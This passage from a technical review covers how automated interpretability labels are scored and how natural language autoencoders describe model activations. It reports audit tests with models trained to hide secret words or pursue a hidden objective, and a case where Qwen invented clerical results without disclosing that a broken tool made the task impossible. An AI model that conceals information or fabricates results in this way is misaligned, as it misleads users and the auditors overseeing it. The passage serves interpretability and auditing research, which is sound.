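With r = 1, f = 0.091 and b = 0.01, this gives the 10% found above. But f has to be measured very accurately. If even 1% of silent tokens fitted the label, its precision would be about 50%. A sample of 50 silent tokens would then contain no false alarm 60% of the time. Real features can be much rarer, and if one fires on 0.01% of the text, the same 1% false-alarm rate lowers precision to about 1%.

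Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, looked for measures that avoid such mistakes. In their example, a neuron fires on pictures of pets, and the six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" gets perfect recall and "dog" gets perfect precision, so neither measure alone can identify "pet" as the right label. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. It is 0.5 for "animal", 0.67 for "dog" and 1 for "pet".

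They turned the idea into two sanity checks. One randomly removes half of the correct matches between a concept and the inputs, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The other adds extra matches, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation failed, however, on top-and-random samples.

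AUC also failed. It is the probability that a randomly chosen firing example gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen silent one, with ties counting half. Researchers often use it for detection and fuzzing. In the legal example, replacing the correct label with "legal text" lowers AUC only from 1 to 0.95, while IoU drops from 1 to 0.1. Oikarinen and colleagues regard their checks as a minimum, so a measure that passes them may still be unreliable.

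The length of the examples matters too. If one in ten tokens in legal text is "court" and the uses are spread at random, about 97% of 32-token legal passages will contain the word. Detection would then barely distinguish the label "legal text" from the label "court", because it tests only whether the feature fires somewhere in the passage. Fuzzing can distinguish them only if some of the marked tokens are other words from legal passages.

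A more direct remedy is to choose silent examples that resemble the firing ones. If all 50 silent tokens in the balanced test came from legal text, the accuracy of the label "legal text" would fall from 95% to 50%. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, built a test like this for features of image models. For each of 1,000 features in each setting, they chose five pairs of images that the model represented similarly but that differed sharply in the feature's activity. GPT-5.6-Terra then picked which image in each pair activated the feature more.

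With only a text label, the model was right 59% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With strongly activating images instead of the label, accuracy was higher in all eight settings, by 0.6 to 5.9 percentage points. The same model had written the labels from such images, so the labels left out some useful information. Adding images with weak activity helped more, raising accuracy to between 68% and 77%.

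### Errors in high-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues examined what a high score meant in the original project. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and tested their labels for false alarms and omissions. To find false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. To find omissions, they searched a large collection of text for places where the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the label.

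Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons, so the labels did contain information. Within this group, a higher simulation score didn't go with a higher F1, but all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which weakens this result as evidence against the score.

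Part of the explanation is that top-and-random scoring rarely includes the examples that would show that a label is too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest texts will all contain "2000". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%. The label will therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about 2001.

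OpenAI claimed only that labels scoring above 0.8 accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity, while Huang and colleagues counted any activity above zero as firing. A label can be right about the strong activity and still miss a lot of weak activity. This could reconcile low recall with the original scores, but it can't explain why a neuron doesn't fire on words that clearly fit its label.

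The choice of examples has a similar effect on newer labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* finds that labels based only on a feature's strongest examples are concise but miss weaker activity, while labels based on the whole range can become too broad. It scores each label on 100 passages where the feature is silent and 100 where it fires, with ten from each tenth of the range of activity. Sampling across the range reveals labels that fit only the strongest examples.

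### How far a score depends on the feature

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether good scores require a trained model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in a control where the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random representation.

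This is probably because a random network still responds similarly to the same word each time. In one random model, a feature fired on "tasks", and its label described nouns for tasks and responsibilities. That label is a little broad but roughly right about when the feature fires. The result therefore shows that a good average score is no evidence that the model has learned a meaningful concept, but it doesn't show that labels with good scores are false.

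Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these features still had high scores. In the random models, features that responded to many different tokens tended to have poor labels. Random versions of the smaller models also scored relatively low, and an earlier study of single-layer models had clearly separated trained from random ones. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models, but they recommend always including a random model for comparison and measuring how abstract the features are.

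The score of a particular label can also depend heavily on which examples researchers happen to draw. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the collection of text, the random sample of firing examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. They did this for features of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

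reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value of 1 would mean that each feature keeps its score when the conditions change. Estimates can fall slightly below zero if scores agree less than they would by chance.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of examples | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.35 and 0.16 |
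| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 and 0.44 | 0.75 and 0.85 | 0.30 and 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.24 and 0.27 |

The first figure in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. Rewording a label made little difference to simulation and detection, which suggests that scores on these tests depend on its meaning. Drawing new examples changed individual scores so much that, on both tests, the ten best features in one sample were little or no more likely than chance to be among the ten best in another. The averages do not show this variation. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text.

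These choices also affected scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder did, so it is risky to compare designs using scores from different papers. Van der Ben and colleagues judge detection the most stable test and fuzzing unreliable throughout, although fuzzing had agreed best with people in the earlier comparison. A test could be reliable but inaccurate if it gave the same misleading score every time.

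### Whether the model uses what the label describes

Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour needs to know what happens when a feature or neuron changes. Huang and colleagues tested this with tasks such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They replaced the activity of neurons with their activity on "The year after 2000 is" and checked whether the answer became 2001, as it should if those neurons carried the year to the answer.

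They used GPT-4's labels and scores to choose which neurons to replace, and compared the results with replacing neurons chosen at random or by directly measuring their activity on the relevant words. On most tasks, neurons chosen by label changed the output no more than random ones, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by measured activity had much larger effects, so the layers did contain suitable neurons, but the labels were a poor way to find them.

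Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. Even the best selections involved hundreds of neurons. The labels may therefore have failed partly because a single neuron is too small a unit. The labels also described only which texts made a neuron fire, as OpenAI acknowledged. A neuron can fire when a text mentions years without determining the answer to a question about them.

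Some features are easier to describe by their effects. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports one that makes the model write words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. To score a label of this kind, a reader sees text that the model wrote with and without the intervention:

intervention score = average log p(label | text with intervention) − average log p(label | ordinary text)

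The intervention score is high if the changed text makes the label much easier to guess. A very strong intervention can make the model repeat the same few words, which are easy to describe, so the comparison should use interventions of equal strength. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. A poor score for predicting activity may therefore mean that the researchers described what activates the feature when they should have described how it affects the model's output.

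*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tests labels against both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. It also generates labels from that effect. One method, VocabProj, finds the tokens in the model's vocabulary that the feature promotes most directly. These labels are especially useful for steering, but they can describe only what individual tokens can express, and the output-based test was "fairly noisy".

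A small study of GPT-2 shows that a feature's activity can differ greatly from its effect on the model's output. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) used sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives an object to the other, whose name the model must supply. Some features fired strongly for one particular name, so a label naming that person would have predicted their activity well. Removing such a feature weakened the model's preference for the right name, but the model still answered correctly 98% of the time after Munigety removed 15 such features. More selective features also tended to have weaker effects (correlation −0.56). The study covers one task on one small model, and other features may have carried the same information as those removed.

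### Making labels more precise

Vague wording makes all these tests harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's labels. A label such as "pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza, so a test of the label partly measures how the reader interprets it. Huang and colleagues suggested that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better than English.

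Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed a language for this purpose. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches the forms of a word, and a "field" matches a category such as colours. A "context" restricts any of these to a subject. The feature from the legal example would have this label:

`@{:context law:}([:symbol court:])`

The label specifies that the feature should fire on the word "court", and only in legal text. Boggust and colleagues compared such labels with two kinds of English label on 100 features per layer of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The new labels were about as accurate and shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for the English ones. They separate the word from its context, so researchers can test each part, but a reader still has to decide what counts as a legal context.

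Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, rely less on examples of activity by examining the model's internal connections. They use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate the computation in part of a layer instead of reproducing its activations. Their first method, WeightLens, finds tokens with unusually strong connections to a feature, either directly or through features in earlier layers. For GPT-2, a direct connection must be at least four standard deviations from the average. The method then keeps only the tokens that activate the feature and builds the label from them without using a language model.

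For features that respond to particular tokens whatever the context, these labels matched or beat those from existing methods on Puri and colleagues' tests. WeightLens can't give a stable description of a feature that depends on context, such as one that fires on "court" only in legal text. A second method, CircuitLens, handles such cases. It takes 100 examples from across the feature's range of activity and traces which earlier words helped the feature fire and which later words it influenced. It then hides the other words, groups examples that involve the same connections, and has a language model describe each group. This shows which words in the passage mattered, which the activity alone may not reveal, but the label's wording again depends on a language model.

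## Rebuilding activations from a written description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation, rather than one small part of a model's internal state as a feature label does. Researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026, with versions for three Claude models (Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6) and several open models.

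### From an activation to text and back

According to Anthropic, the method uses three copies of one language model. The first copy, the target, never changes and only supplies activations. For the Claude models, these came from one layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The other two copies become the verbalizer, which writes a description of the activations, and the reconstructor, which rebuilds the activations from that description.

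A language model normally turns each input token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before the first layer. The verbalizer's prompt contains an instruction to describe an activation in four or five text snippets, followed by a placeholder token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, and the verbalizer then generates its description one token at a time. Its input never includes the text that the target model was processing.

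The activation comes from deep in the network but enters the verbalizer at the input. Before inserting it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues multiply it by a fixed factor that makes it much larger than a typical embedding. They suspect that the extra size lets it pass through the early layers nearly unchanged and reach layers that can use it, but they haven't studied this carefully.

The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the target activation came from. It reads the description inside a second fixed prompt and produces its own activation at the prompt's last token. An affine map, which multiplies this activation by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector, turns it into the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld explain that the map is needed to move the reconstructor's activation into the region of the space where target activations lie. The two kinds of activation lie in different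 regions because the reconstructor has just read a description, while the target activation comes from a model partway through the original text.

Training tries to make the squared distance between the two activations as small as possible:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding entries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale every activation to length 1.

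The reconstructor learns from this loss by ordinary regression. A small change to its parameters moves ĥ slightly, so we can calculate which changes would bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer affects the loss only through the words it writes, and words can't be changed by small amounts, so the same calculation isn't available. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, trying several descriptions and making those that give a lower loss more likely.

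Suppose the verbalizer writes four descriptions of one activation, and the reconstructions have errors of 0.20, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.10. The average error is 0.15, so training makes the last two descriptions more likely and the first two less likely, without anyone checking what the descriptions mean. The reconstructor learns from the same four descriptions at the same time, so each model keeps adapting to the other.

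### Why training begins with summaries

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the results depend heavily on how the two models are initialized. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first initialized both as copies of the target model. The verbalizer had never received a deep activation in place of an embedding, and it wrote nonsense. In some of these runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

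They therefore added a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points, recorded the target's activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each truncated text. They then trained the verbalizer to write the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

The prompt for these summaries asked Claude to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" as it predicted the next word, and to list the four or five most important features. One text about a Korean royal court broke off at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary covered the formal historical style, the coming account of a cabinet meeting and the need to finish the name "Joseon".

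NLA descriptions sound like reports of a model's thinking partly because Claude wrote the training examples that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their prompt to Claude "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary text instead of conversations, so that Claude wouldn't speculate about an AI assistant's thoughts.

Reinforcement learning could still pull the verbalizer away from readable English. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtract a penalty for drift:

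objective = reconstruction reward − β × drift from the warm start

Drift measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for each next token have moved from those it had after the warm start. A larger β keeps the style closer to the summaries but leaves the verbalizer less freedom to improve the reconstruction. The penalty also preserves mistakes the verbalizer learned during the warm start, along with everything else it learned there.

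Writing quality still declined steadily during training. Part of the decline may have come from the logarithm that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied to the reward because some of Gemma 3 27B's activations were extremely long and produced huge errors. Rescaling all activations to length 1 later made the logarithm unnecessary. In informal tests without it, training was slower, but the writing was substantially better at the same reconstruction score. Verbalizers with equal scores can therefore differ considerably in readability.

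### Fraction of variance explained

Researchers usually report the loss as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so the denominator is the error from guessing that average every time. If this baseline error is 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, then FVE = 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing the average gives 0, perfect recovery gives 1, and a reconstructor that does worse than that guess gets a negative score.

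Some researchers report cosine similarity instead, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For two activations of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so an error of 0.15 corresponds to a similarity of 0.925. Cosine similarity can make a weak result look good. If the baseline error is 0.5, a reconstructor that always output the average direction would have a similarity of about 0.71, and a similarity of 0.8 would mean an error of 0.4 and an FVE of only 0.2.

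In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, the warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. For Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 AI processors.

Others have reached similar scores. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and got about 0.75. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by a developer called ceselder, reports a rise from 0.53 to about 0.78 over 800 steps. Some of these figures were measured on training data, such as the FVE of 0.752 that kitft gives in *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, the page for one of the released verbalizers. The score could be lower on unfamiliar kinds of text.

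FVE is also a poor guide to which of two models has the better NLA. Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than both Haiku models throughout training, yet its descriptions did best on four of the five tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used.

### Gains during training

Those five tests have known answers, so they can show whether descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves. In one test, the target model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square marking one option. The square marks either the correct option every time or a wrong one every time. Bazzani and Mossing, who later adapted the test, write in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that it aims to show whether the descriptions accurately report which pattern the square follows.

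The descriptions improved on the tests for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On classification questions, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the activation may lack the missing information, the test may be noisy, or the information may be hard to put into words. Since accuracy started at 83%, the warm start had also already supplied most of what these questions needed. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are useful for comparing NLAs but don't show that anyone needs an NLA to answer such questions.

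Lek and colleagues found a clearer improvement on their harder test, which uses pairs of nearly identical texts such as the two about lending a book. After the warm start, the correct answer was typically about two to three times as probable with the right description as with the mismatched one. This ratio rose to between three and eleven within a few hundred training updates. Lek and colleagues caution that the ratio can also rise because the mismatched descriptions become more misleading. False claims also increased over the same training runs.

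### A version that finds the right activation but misses the answer

Chalnev (2026) had independently published a very similar method two months earlier in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. The method used activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The warm start used about 50,000 examples of answering questions about activations or predicting the surrounding tokens. In the second stage, the verbalizer wrote four descriptions of each activation, and the reward was the cosine similarity between the original and the reconstruction. The similarity reached about 0.8, which means an FVE of at most 0.6.

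Chalnev then rebuilt 1,000 activations from their descriptions and looked for each one's closest match among the originals. This match was correct 95.7% of the time. By this test the descriptions look very specific, but they did much worse when GPT-5 used them to answer simple questions about the text. The table compares GPT-5's accuracy with that of probes, for activations at the last token and for averages over all tokens.

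| Question about the text | Probe, last token | Description, last token | Probe, average | Description, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% | 87.0% | 79.5% |
| What is the person's gender? | 81.0% | 61.3% | 96.2% | 70.8% |
| Is it about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% | 98.5% | 91.2% |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% | 96.7% | 63.4% |
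| Which language is it? | 99.5% | 50.7% | 99.2% | 54.8% |

The result in the last row is close to random guessing. Chalnev suspected this was because the verbalizer had been trained only on English. Training another version on several languages raised the description scores to 78.5% and 85.5%, but the probes still did better.

The probes had an advantage because Chalnev trained each one to answer a single question, while the verbalizer had to describe an activation without knowing the question. Even so, the comparison shows that the activations contained information that the descriptions left out. Descriptions may still be useful, since a researcher may not know the right question in advance.

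The gap is clearest in arithmetic. Chalnev gave the model expressions such as "4 * 7 = " and took the activation just before the answer. When the answer had two digits, the description never contained it exactly in 50 attempts, but a probe at the same position identified the first digit every time. The descriptions mostly mentioned numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the calculation was.

Both results make sense because picking one activation out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, the equivalent of ten yes-or-no answers. If the activations come from varied texts, the topic, the style and a few nearby words may be enough to identify the right one, even if the description doesn't contain the answer to a particular question. For example, one description of a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob had Sarah giving away marbles. The characters and objects are wrong,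 but a girl giving away things that someone is counting is unusual enough to help identify the activation.

Chalnev concluded that the training rewards text that puts the reconstructor into a state similar to the original, whether or not the text describes that state. Repeating the original passage would do this very well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limited descriptions to fewer than 500 tokens, which rules out copying a long passage in full, but the descriptions sometimes quote sentences from it.

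Bazzani and Mossing measured how much a reconstructor can gain from copied words alone. Given only the last 12 tokens of the original text and no description, a reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.64. They also tested an NLA whose verbalizer received activations from 12 consecutive positions. It scored about 0.8, and its descriptions reproduced an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. Much of a good score can therefore come from words that anyone with the original text already has. This NLA still did about as well as the ordinary one on most of their other tests, so the copying hadn't yet made its descriptions less useful.

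### What the score leaves out

An FVE of 0.7 means that the reconstruction captures 70% of the variance in the activations, not that the description contains 70% of the facts in them. Variance measures how much the numbers differ from one activation to another, and an important fact may change them very little. Suppose a model's suspicion that a user is lying accounts for 1% of the variance. Omitting it from the description lowers the FVE by at most 0.01, which might be too little to notice. The missing 20% to 40% of the variance could contain many such facts, or mostly unimportant detail.

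The score doesn't reflect an activation's length, because researchers rescale every activation before comparing it. Denamganaï also points out that the loss compares each reconstruction with a single target. The verbalizer isn't trained to rule out similar activations that need a different description. If two activations differ only in who lent a book to whom, a description that fits both may increase the loss only slightly.

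Each NLA also covers only one layer, so it may miss information that the target model uses early and then discards. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that earlier researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective, descriptions from an NLA just before the middle of the network included the relevant concept, but those from an NLA at two-thirds depth did not.

Finally, the verbalizer doesn't show which part of an activation led it to write a particular sentence. A researcher can inspect a probe's calculation, but the verbalizer is a complete language model and may add conclusions of its own.

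### Adding layers and positions

Bazzani and Mossing tried to recover some of the missing information by giving the verbalizer more input. They started with an ordinary NLA for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and built tests that resemble an audit, in which investigators look for knowledge or past actions that are missing from a model's own reports.

Some tests cover facts that a model can infer from a text but struggles to state, such as a blogger's age, the period when a book was written or an essay writer's native language. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for these facts with 32 different wordings. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions helped Qwen with information that a stronger model could have found without them.

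Other tests used versions of Qwen3-8B trained to keep a secret word. For six of the 20 words, including "snow" and "ship", the ordinary NLA revealed the word more reliably from an earlier layer's activation, even though it was trained only on layer 24. This was good evidence that reading a single layer misses some information.

Bazzani and Mossing next trained a verbalizer on activations from layers 8 through 35 at once. The reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24, because rebuilding more layers brought no clear benefit. The new version was better than the ordinary NLA at revealing the six secret words and at noticing concepts the researchers had added to the target's activations at layer 12. The second improvement is unsurprising, because the verbalizer could now read layer 12. On the remaining tests, the new version did about as well as the ordinary NLA or better.

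They also added information from earlier in the text by averaging all the earlier layer-24 activations, with weights for each position that the NLA learned. This helped identify a book's historical period, perhaps because the clues are spread across a whole passage, but made little difference elsewhere.

The final version combined these two changes with brief training against false claims. It beat the ordinary NLA on most tests but did no better at judging a blogger's age or at detecting when a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

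The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A different kind of averaging can reduce the computation by producing a single description of the average activation over a window of text. Whether this works depends on how widely the model spreads the information across tokens. The secret word appeared mostly in descriptions of the first token of the assistant's reply, so averaging over wider windows diluted its signal.

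Averaging over a wider window made invented facts more likely to be detected, until the window became longer than the invented passage. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it produced a made-up result without disclosing this. Wider windows helped because descriptions of any activation in the invented passage were about equally likely to contain signs of the fabrication, such as "mock license records".

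An NLA can also describe the difference between two models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of models altered to have a secret word with those of the original models. The descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most altered models. Further reinforcement learning on such differences improved the results, even for altered models not used in that training.

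### When better reconstruction makes descriptions less useful

Bazzani and Mossing tracked their test scores over 500 training steps, averaged across 12 runs. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the scores for secret words and added concepts kept rising for most of training, while two others fell even though reconstruction was still improving.

The two falling scores were for historical period and for maths problems that Qwen had to answer without writing out any working. For the maths problems, a judge checked whether a description of the activation just before the answer mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula. Qwen may have used a different method, so this score measures how often descriptions mention relevant mathematics, not how often they are right about Qwen's reasoning.

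Bazzani and Mossing suggest that their descriptions, which could be at most 150 tokens long, leave out more useful information in favour of information that better helps reconstruction. If naming the method lowered the reconstruction error by 0.001, and quoting a few more words of the problem lowered it by 0.004 in the same space, training would favour the quotation, even though an auditor who already has the problem would learn more from the method. Information from other layers is especially likely to be left out, because training rewards it only if it helps rebuild layer 24.

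This would also explain why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw steady gains on their own tests. Several of these tests cover facts about the text, such as whether the square marks the right answer, and such facts probably help to rebuild an activation. But Bazzani and Mossing used a much smaller model, so the tests may not be the only reason for the difference.

The scores that stayed flat may have a different cause. For the test on misleading hints, Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations contain little information about what the model would have answered without the hint. They point to Karvonen and colleagues' finding that descriptions of activations didn't help predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour. Denamganaï's results on a similar task with two other models count against this explanation. A probe could detect from those models' activations whether a hint had caused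 the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. So in those models, at least, the verbalizer omitted information that the activations contained.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had seen a milder form of the same problem when they retrained verbalizers from Opus 4.6 to answer specific questions about activations. Every verbalizer did better than a plain copy of the model with the same retraining. But more reconstruction training didn't consistently help, and the verbalizer with only the warm start sometimes beat those with more. Another preparation, which takes less compute and teaches a model to reproduce the tokens just before an activation, was often competitive with the full method.

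These results make FVE a poor guide to when training should stop. Someone who needs descriptions for an audit would do better to compare versions from different stages of training on questions like those in the audit. Bazzani and Mossing recommend using a wide range of such tests, because the version best at revealing a secret word may not be the best at identifying how a model solved a problem.

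## False statements that still rebuild the activation

The length limit pushes training to remove text that doesn't help rebuild the activation. This may remove some false claims, but many others help with reconstruction. In some experiments, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

### Deleting one claim at a time

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this hope on the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims that it could check against the text, then judged whether each was true and how specific it was. The researchers removed one claim at a time and rebuilt the activation from what remained:

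effect of a claim = error without the claim − error with it

Removing true claims increased the error more than removing false ones. Among the false claims, removing those related to the subject of the text increased the error more than removing unrelated ones. Both patterns held on average but were noisy for single texts, so a claim's effect on the error is weak evidence of whether it is true.

Given these results, false claims could still survive training. Suppose that deleting a true claim raises the error by 0.010, deleting a related false claim raises it by 0.004, and deleting an unrelated one raises it by 0.001. Including the related false claim still lowers the error, so training will keep it unless the verbalizer learns to replace it with something that lowers the error more.

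One description of a text about Korean historical records said that the text mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The text did not name that source, but the description had the right country and the right kind of document. Errors like this were typical. According to Zhang and Turner, 64% of this NLA's claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of its claims about named people, places or works and 24% of its claims about details.

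Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur. They ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim in the final token's description was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens.

The length limit may also constrain descriptions less than it seems to. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* describes NLAs for Qwen3-8B trained with a small penalty for every token. The penalty shortened the descriptions by about 40%, with a fairly small loss of FVE. Much of an ordinary description must therefore contribute little to reconstruction, and a false claim in that part hardly worsens it.

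### Starting from false summaries

Zhang and Turner tested what happens when an NLA is trained on falsehoods from the start. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code. For one, Claude wrote the usual summaries for the warm start. For the other, Claude worked out what a model would use to predict the next words, then wrote related nonsense instead.

One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, which are Latin American textile pictures. In its false summary, Claude said they came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century and that a list of exactly seven grains would follow. But Claude correctly gave the text's last word, "wheat". It nearly always quoted a text's ending correctly, even though its instructions were to make every statement false.

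| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of the reconstructor after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

To measure truth, Zhang and Turner ran both NLAs on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each claim it could check from 0 for false to 1 for fully true, with instructions to be lenient about partial credit. By this measure, 99.3% of the claims from the NLA that started with false statements were still false at the end, yet it reconstructed activations almost as well as the other NLA.

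The decline from 21% to 7.6% in the ordinary NLA is more troubling because that NLA started from honest summaries, and training for reconstruction made its descriptions less truthful. Zhang and Turner used a small, fairly old model and a fifth of the usual training documents, so the decline may be smaller in other NLAs. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had an FVE of 0.61, lower than either of theirs, but its descriptions contained far more true claims.

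The two NLAs' descriptions could be hard to tell apart. One test text explained how to follow work on an exercise machine with exercises against a partner's resistance, and broke off at "exer". The ordinary NLA described it as marketing for exercise equipment for elderly and disabled people. The other NLA described it as a book about exercise for rehabilitation. Both got the general subject and the last fragment right, but almost everything else wrong.

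In the experiments described earlier, training removed almost all mention of Carthage. At the end of the run with the metaphors, two descriptions in 1,000 mentioned it. Neither expressed any affection for it, and one referred to a graduate of Carthage College. Claude's false summaries varied with the text, unlike the fixed sentence about Carthage, so the reconstructor could learn something from them.

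### How much depends on the ending

The correct endings may explain much of the false NLA's success. *Some observations about NLA explanations* examines descriptions of 40,000 activations from Gemma 3 12B, half from ordinary documents and half from chats. Almost all the descriptions its author read named the kind of document, quoted and explained a nearby passage, and then described the final token and what might follow it. This format probably comes from the warm start, where the instructions asked Claude to end with an analysis of the last token.

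Removing the first two paragraphs of a description hardly affected the reconstruction, but removing the last one made it much worse. Replacing a paragraph with one from an unrelated description did more harm than removing it, so incorrect text can distort the reconstructor's output.

One weakness of deletion tests is that the reconstructor never trained on descriptions with missing paragraphs. Zhang and Turner avoided this by training another NLA with only the last paragraph of each of Claude's summaries. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps, compared with 0.70 for the full version after 780. A description of the last token and its likely continuation is therefore nearly enough to reach the usual score. Bazzani and Mossing similarly found that a reconstructor can reach 0.64 from the last 12 tokens of the text alone.

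A quick follow-up experiment first trained its verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the text, which it did badly. The FVE was only 0.19 after this warm start, but reinforcement learning raised it to 0.67, about the same as an ordinary NLA. The verbalizer had learned to write imitations of the original text. For a text about paleo recipes, it wrote a new passage on the same subject that ended with the right token, "macaron". A mostly false description and an invented passage can both score about as well as an ordinary description.

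Zhang and Turner also suggest that the false statements may follow a pattern that the reconstructor learns to interpret. Both explanations could be correct.

### Useful descriptions with mostly unsupported claims

Lek and colleagues measured usefulness and truth separately. They used the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three judges and limited what each could see:

- The utility judge sees only the description and answers questions about the text, the words that came next, or whether the target model answered, refused or asked for clarification.
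- The source-support judge sees the description and the text. It labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and has to quote evidence for the first two.
- The writing judge sees only the description and marks unclear wording, contradictions and repetition.

The table gives results for four NLAs released by Anthropic. Random guessing would pick the real continuation from ten candidates 10% of the time.

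| Target model | Questions about the text | Choosing the continuation | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of tokens in those claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
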